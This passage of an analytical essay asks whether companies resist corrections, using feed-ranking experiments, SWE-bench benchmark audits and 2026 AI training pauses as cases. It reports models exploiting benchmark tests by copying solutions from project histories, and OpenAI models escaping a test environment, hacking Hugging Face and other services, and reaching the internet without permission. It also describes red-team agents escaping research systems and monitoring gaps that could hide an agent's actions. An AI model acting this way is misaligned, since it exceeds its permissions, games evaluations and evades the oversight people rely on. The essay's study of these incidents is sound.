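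Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. Anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because people saw fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards their own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Stated preferences are therefore also a proxy, and ranking by them could narrow what people see. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between equally popular tweets, this problem largely disappeared. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with far more might get different results.

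*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a ranking method that lets users set weights on values such as tradition or care for others. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that matched their values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement.

Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta altered the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users. They restored chronological order, removed reshared posts, showed less from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) includes a summary of this work, which reports that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. We Demain's *Algorithme de X* notes that the chronological feed reduced engagement and changed the content people saw, but didn't change their opinions.

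Stray and colleagues ran a longer test without the platforms' help. They used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 election. Participants received either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. One promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, while another inserted news from reliable and politically varied sources.

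Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other party fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This change is small, but the gap has been widening by only about 0.6 points a year in the United States. The alternatives had no significant effect on seven of the ten outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance, including support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news.

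The new rankings had mixed effects on time spent, the platforms' own measure. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. At least on X, then, the existing ranking did not maximise even the time people spent there. Users also reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 SD), mainly those who were shown extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. A platform that adopted these rankings would have to weigh less hostility against a less pleasant feed.

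All these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while creators kept posting for the ordinary algorithm. If engagement ranking does most of its harm by influencing what creators produce, as Clementson suggests, these experiments miss most of that harm and most of the benefit of removing it. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect for this reason. It might, but creators could also learn to imitate compassion as well as they learned to provoke, and no experiment has been large enough to test this.

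### Switching an algorithm off

A study of X suggests that a correction may also come too late for people who have already used the algorithm. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Before the study, 76 per cent had used the algorithm, according to La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador*, so the researchers could compare those who switched it on with those who switched it off.

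The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing* reports that switching on X's algorithm made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalties and hostility to the other side did not measurably change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction.

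Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off, so the activists' posts also appeared in the chronological feed. These earlier choices stayed in place without anyone opposing the correction or having to adapt to it. The result may also help explain the 2020 studies, because removing an algorithm from people who have used it for years is a poor test of how it first affected them. Anyone can unfollow an account, so the effect is far from lock-in, but a reformer who wanted to undo it would have to change more than the ranking.

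Another study of X found that weighting replies heavily could lead the algorithm to promote posts that conflicted with users' values. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and their colleagues studied the feeds of 715 Americans in autumn 2024. Users' values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.302) but negatively with those in posts the algorithm promoted (−0.150), according to Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan* (2026). People tended to like posts they agreed with and reply to posts that annoyed them. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, but X's algorithm could weight them up to 27 times as heavily as likes. At that weight, replies would have supplied about two-thirds of the total weight if every other interaction had counted the same as a like.

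Epstein stressed that the study was purely observational, so it cannot prove that the weight on replies caused the mismatch (Mint, *Not impressed with a political post on X?*). The algorithm's prioritisation of enraging posts affected Democrats disproportionately, according to Bonk's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). Democrats replied to posts that clashed with their values more often than other users did, but Epstein said that explaining this difference would take further research.

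### Can platforms correct themselves?

Companies have repeatedly changed these algorithms after billions of people had come to use them. Facebook replaced its main ranking measure, YouTube replaced its own more than once, and no algorithm acted to prevent this. One of Clarke's critics cited YouTube's changes as evidence against lock-in. The record supports that critic on the narrow question of whether people can still find and fix faults in these algorithms.

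A pessimist can reply that corrections survive only while they leave the main business measure unharmed. Optimising for MSI reduced the time people spent on Facebook but helped to keep them coming back. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. Many advertisers avoid borderline videos, so YouTube loses little by recommending fewer of them, and the company says that responsibility is good for business. The repair that Zuckerberg declined to extend might have reduced MSI.

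The 20 per cent fall in YouTube's views does not clearly contradict the pessimist, because YouTube was abandoning views as its measure and may well have expected more satisfied viewers to stay longer. However, almost any lasting correction can be explained as good for business in the long run, which weakens the pessimist's case. A fair test would need a company that kept a correction for years, without outside pressure, even though it clearly reduced revenue or the number of users. None of these cases qualifies. Facebook's retreat from political content in 2021 might have caused such losses, but it followed heavy public criticism.

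The pessimist's account therefore fits the known decisions better, at least for large corrections that a company makes voluntarily. It allows for more improvement than it seems to, because some corrections cost the business very little. Stray and colleagues reduced hostility while changing the time people spent on each site by well under a minute a day. But the benefits were also small, and a correction large enough to transform what creators produce could cost much more.

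In these cases the obstacle was usually a decision by executives, which a law could override. A regulator would then need measurements that the company does not control, and those remain hard to get. Stray, Gauthier, Epstein and their colleagues all had to rely on volunteers who installed browser extensions. Stray and colleagues could not alter the feeds in mobile apps, where people do most of their scrolling.

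## How AI developers have corrected benchmarks and their own pace

AI developers, like the owners of social media platforms, mostly decide for themselves when to correct what they are doing. Since 2024 they have twice replaced a popular test of programming ability, and in 2026 some of them tried to slow down their own work. A developer risks little by replacing a test, but it could lose its lead over rivals by slowing down.

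### Repairing a coding test

SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, tests whether an AI system can fix faults in real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task is based on a fault that somebody reported and a programmer fixed. The system gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code to fix the fault. The edited code must then pass a set of automated tests that the system is not shown. Some check that the fault is gone, and others check that the edit has not broken anything else.

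The share of benchmark tasks a model solves is a proxy for its programming ability. OpenAI also used this score to judge how well its models could act without supervision, an ability it treats as a possible danger, so a score that was too low could make a model look safer than it was.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains why many scores were too low. Programmers had written the tests to check their own fix, so the tests could reject other correct solutions. In one task, a user had reported that a setting had no effect. To pass, a system had to make the software display a warning with the exact wording the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the system could not read.

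OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench had 93 developers screen 1,699 of its tasks, with three people checking each. They dropped a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68.3 per cent. Reviewers flagged 38.3 per cent for vague descriptions and 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject correct solutions, and many tasks had both faults. OpenAI thought the filter was probably too strict. In August 2024 it released 500 of the surviving tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

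The best score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16 per cent on the old set to 33.2 per cent on the new one. The new set contained a larger share of easy tasks, which explains part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

### Bad tests and leaked answers

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9 per cent, a rise of only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. Most of the faulty tasks had tests that required details or checked functions that the task description did not mention.

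The figure of 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the full set, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 tasks are faulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had been confident that only 5 to 10 per cent of the set was faulty, partly because three people had already checked every task. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

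A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6 per cent, so the best models seemed close to that limit. However, some models were also solving tasks that should have been nearly impossible, including 31 solved by GPT-5.2. In one, the tests required a new parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes.

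To look for more leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for such hints. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that leaks were likely, because developers train their models on public code.

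Bad tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it. The two errors might roughly cancel out, but nobody could tell from the score alone.

### The replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting results on the Verified set and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had launched the previous September. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) promised harder tasks and code that models had not seen. OpenAI checked the new benchmark and found fewer and milder leaks than in Verified. But the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

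In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first, AI agents that could run the code investigated each task before a researcher made the final judgement. This identified 200 broken tasks. In the second, five human engineers reviewed each task, and they identified 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, gives a lower estimate from an independent audit, which found 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable. Its author had raised the problem with the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

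| Set | Audit | Tasks examined | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | August 2024 | 1,699 sampled tasks | 68.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | February 2026 | 138 often-failed tasks out of 500 | 59.4% (at least 16% of the full set) |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | July 2026 | 731 screened, 286 in depth | 27.4% (agents) or 34.1% (engineers) |

The auditors used different standards, so the falling percentages do not prove that the tests got better. In 2024 a single objection was enough to reject a task. The 2026 audit of the Verified set covered only tasks where a strong model had struggled, and the audit of SWE-bench Pro also counted overly lenient tests as flaws.

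Lenient tests let incomplete fixes pass. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 of the 80.3 points, so at least 10 must have come from broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or remembered answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history of changes.

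### Mostly error correction

The faulty tests were in the benchmark before any developer tried to score well on it, so removing them was ordinary error correction. Leaked answers are harder to classify. A model trained on public code will pick up some answers even if its developer has never heard of the benchmark, but a developer that profits from high scores has little reason to look for the leaks.

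A model that copies a solution from a project's history is clearly exploiting the proxy. Scale AI had designed its benchmark to resist leaks, but some models found the answers in project histories instead. This resembles one cycle of a proxy treadmill, but most of the faults that led OpenAI to abandon the two sets were unrelated to this copying.

The episode also gives little support to Christiano's fourth premise, that systems outgrow human understanding. Engineers could explain each kind of fault in ordinary language, and OpenAI says better models have made such faults easier to find. But companies had relied on the scores for months before the corrections came. OpenAI recommended the Verified set for 18 months and SWE-bench Pro for about five. The difference may be chance, since there are only two cases.

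No developer seems to have fought either change, and none had much to gain by defending a test on which the best models already scored near the maximum. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new tasks specifically for testing AI. Keeping those tasks private would make the answers less likely to leak, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check the tests for faults.

### OpenAI's pauses

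In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. In September, another OpenAI model gained limited internet access without permission. OpenAI paused some of its training after each incident.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI said the new security measures had brought great cost and delays to its research. Monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

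According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards as models become more capable, not simply as a reaction to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at a briefing that it was also urgent to prepare for the same kind of development outside the company.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after its September pause, though it did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found.

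As far as outsiders can tell, the pauses took effect, but it is less certain that the repairs worked. OpenAI had begun to tighten its security by August, yet a model still reached the internet in September. After later tests, the company said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but more difficult routes may still exist. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this.

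Whether the AI systems resisted depends on the correction. When OpenAI explained the August pause, it mentioned no attempt by a model to prevent it. In the September incident, a model did get past a security barrier, but internet access helps with many tasks. By the test proposed earlier, the incident is therefore evidence of adaptation unless something else points to opposition. A model that can hide its actions from monitoring would be better able to oppose a correction if it ever had a reason to.

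### A delay that outsiders cannot check

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge body of data. This delay, the company's most recent, did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model.

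UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei said would make up for some of the delay. He said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

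Anthropic adopted another rule as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier (the most capable AI in existence), it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety. A team that wanted to keep using the model could adapt by describing its project as safety work.

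The same article points out that no outsider saw the original November date, and none will see the day training starts. However, there is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had told investors in October, in its filing to go public, that it had delayed a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The newsletter accepts that there was some delay, but notes that the company released other models on schedule.

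Investors did not visibly resist the delay. Anthropic warned in its filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, but its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. An index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

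Anthropic can use the delay to train one model more safely whatever its rivals do, but it can slow the frontier only by as much as its lead over them. If Anthropic is in the lead and its nearest rival is four weeks behind, a six-week delay holds the frontier back by only four weeks, after which the rival's model is the most advanced. The rival does nothing to resist the correction, which falls short because it covers only one company.

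### Whether companies can slow down together

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had described this difficulty in a joint statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories, who included Pachocki, wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Critch had this kind of pressure in mind when he described robust agent-agnostic processes. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, which would be a meta-level correction. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

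*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September, after Amodei published the first of two essays on the subject. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, agreeing to police themselves. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that there were no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

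On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before any developer uses a new model to build the next. His company had accepted a wait of 14 days, which suggests it was willing to do much less alone. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people in intelligence.

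These requests suggest that profitable companies do not block every correction, though a cynic could answer that a company loses nothing by asking for a law it does not expect to pass. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of Amodei's proposals but thinks Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself while promoting good practice.

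### The case against slowing down

The clearest opposition to Amodei's proposals came from David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology. He called them regulatory capture, arguing that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can absorb but small firms with many specialised models cannot. If he is right, a rule meant to make AI safer would also protect the largest companies from competition. Supporters of regulation reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. That is a reason to cover small models, but it does not make compliance cheaper for small firms. Sacks's objection counts as opposition in the sense used here, and a good correction would still have to answer it.

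Amodei rejects a complete halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. A delay postpones those benefits for everyone, including people who would never have suffered from the risks.

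The argument about authoritarian states depends on how China would respond. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months before release, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to copy it, so the gap might hardly change. Restricting American companies' computing power would reduce their lead, though probably not eliminate it. Espionage or a Chinese breakthrough could make these projections wrong.

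Eli Lifland accepts that China matters but reaches the opposite conclusion to Amodei's. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so he wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

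Any agreement between rivals also needs a measure that all of them trust. In November Pachocki proposed *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Companies would agree not to go beyond a set score until they could monitor their models well enough. He argued that perplexity had stayed meaningful while benchmarks became outdated. But Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that he conceded it does not directly track the tasks people care about. Better reasoning techniques can also make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company at the limit could use them to keep advancing without breaking the agreement.
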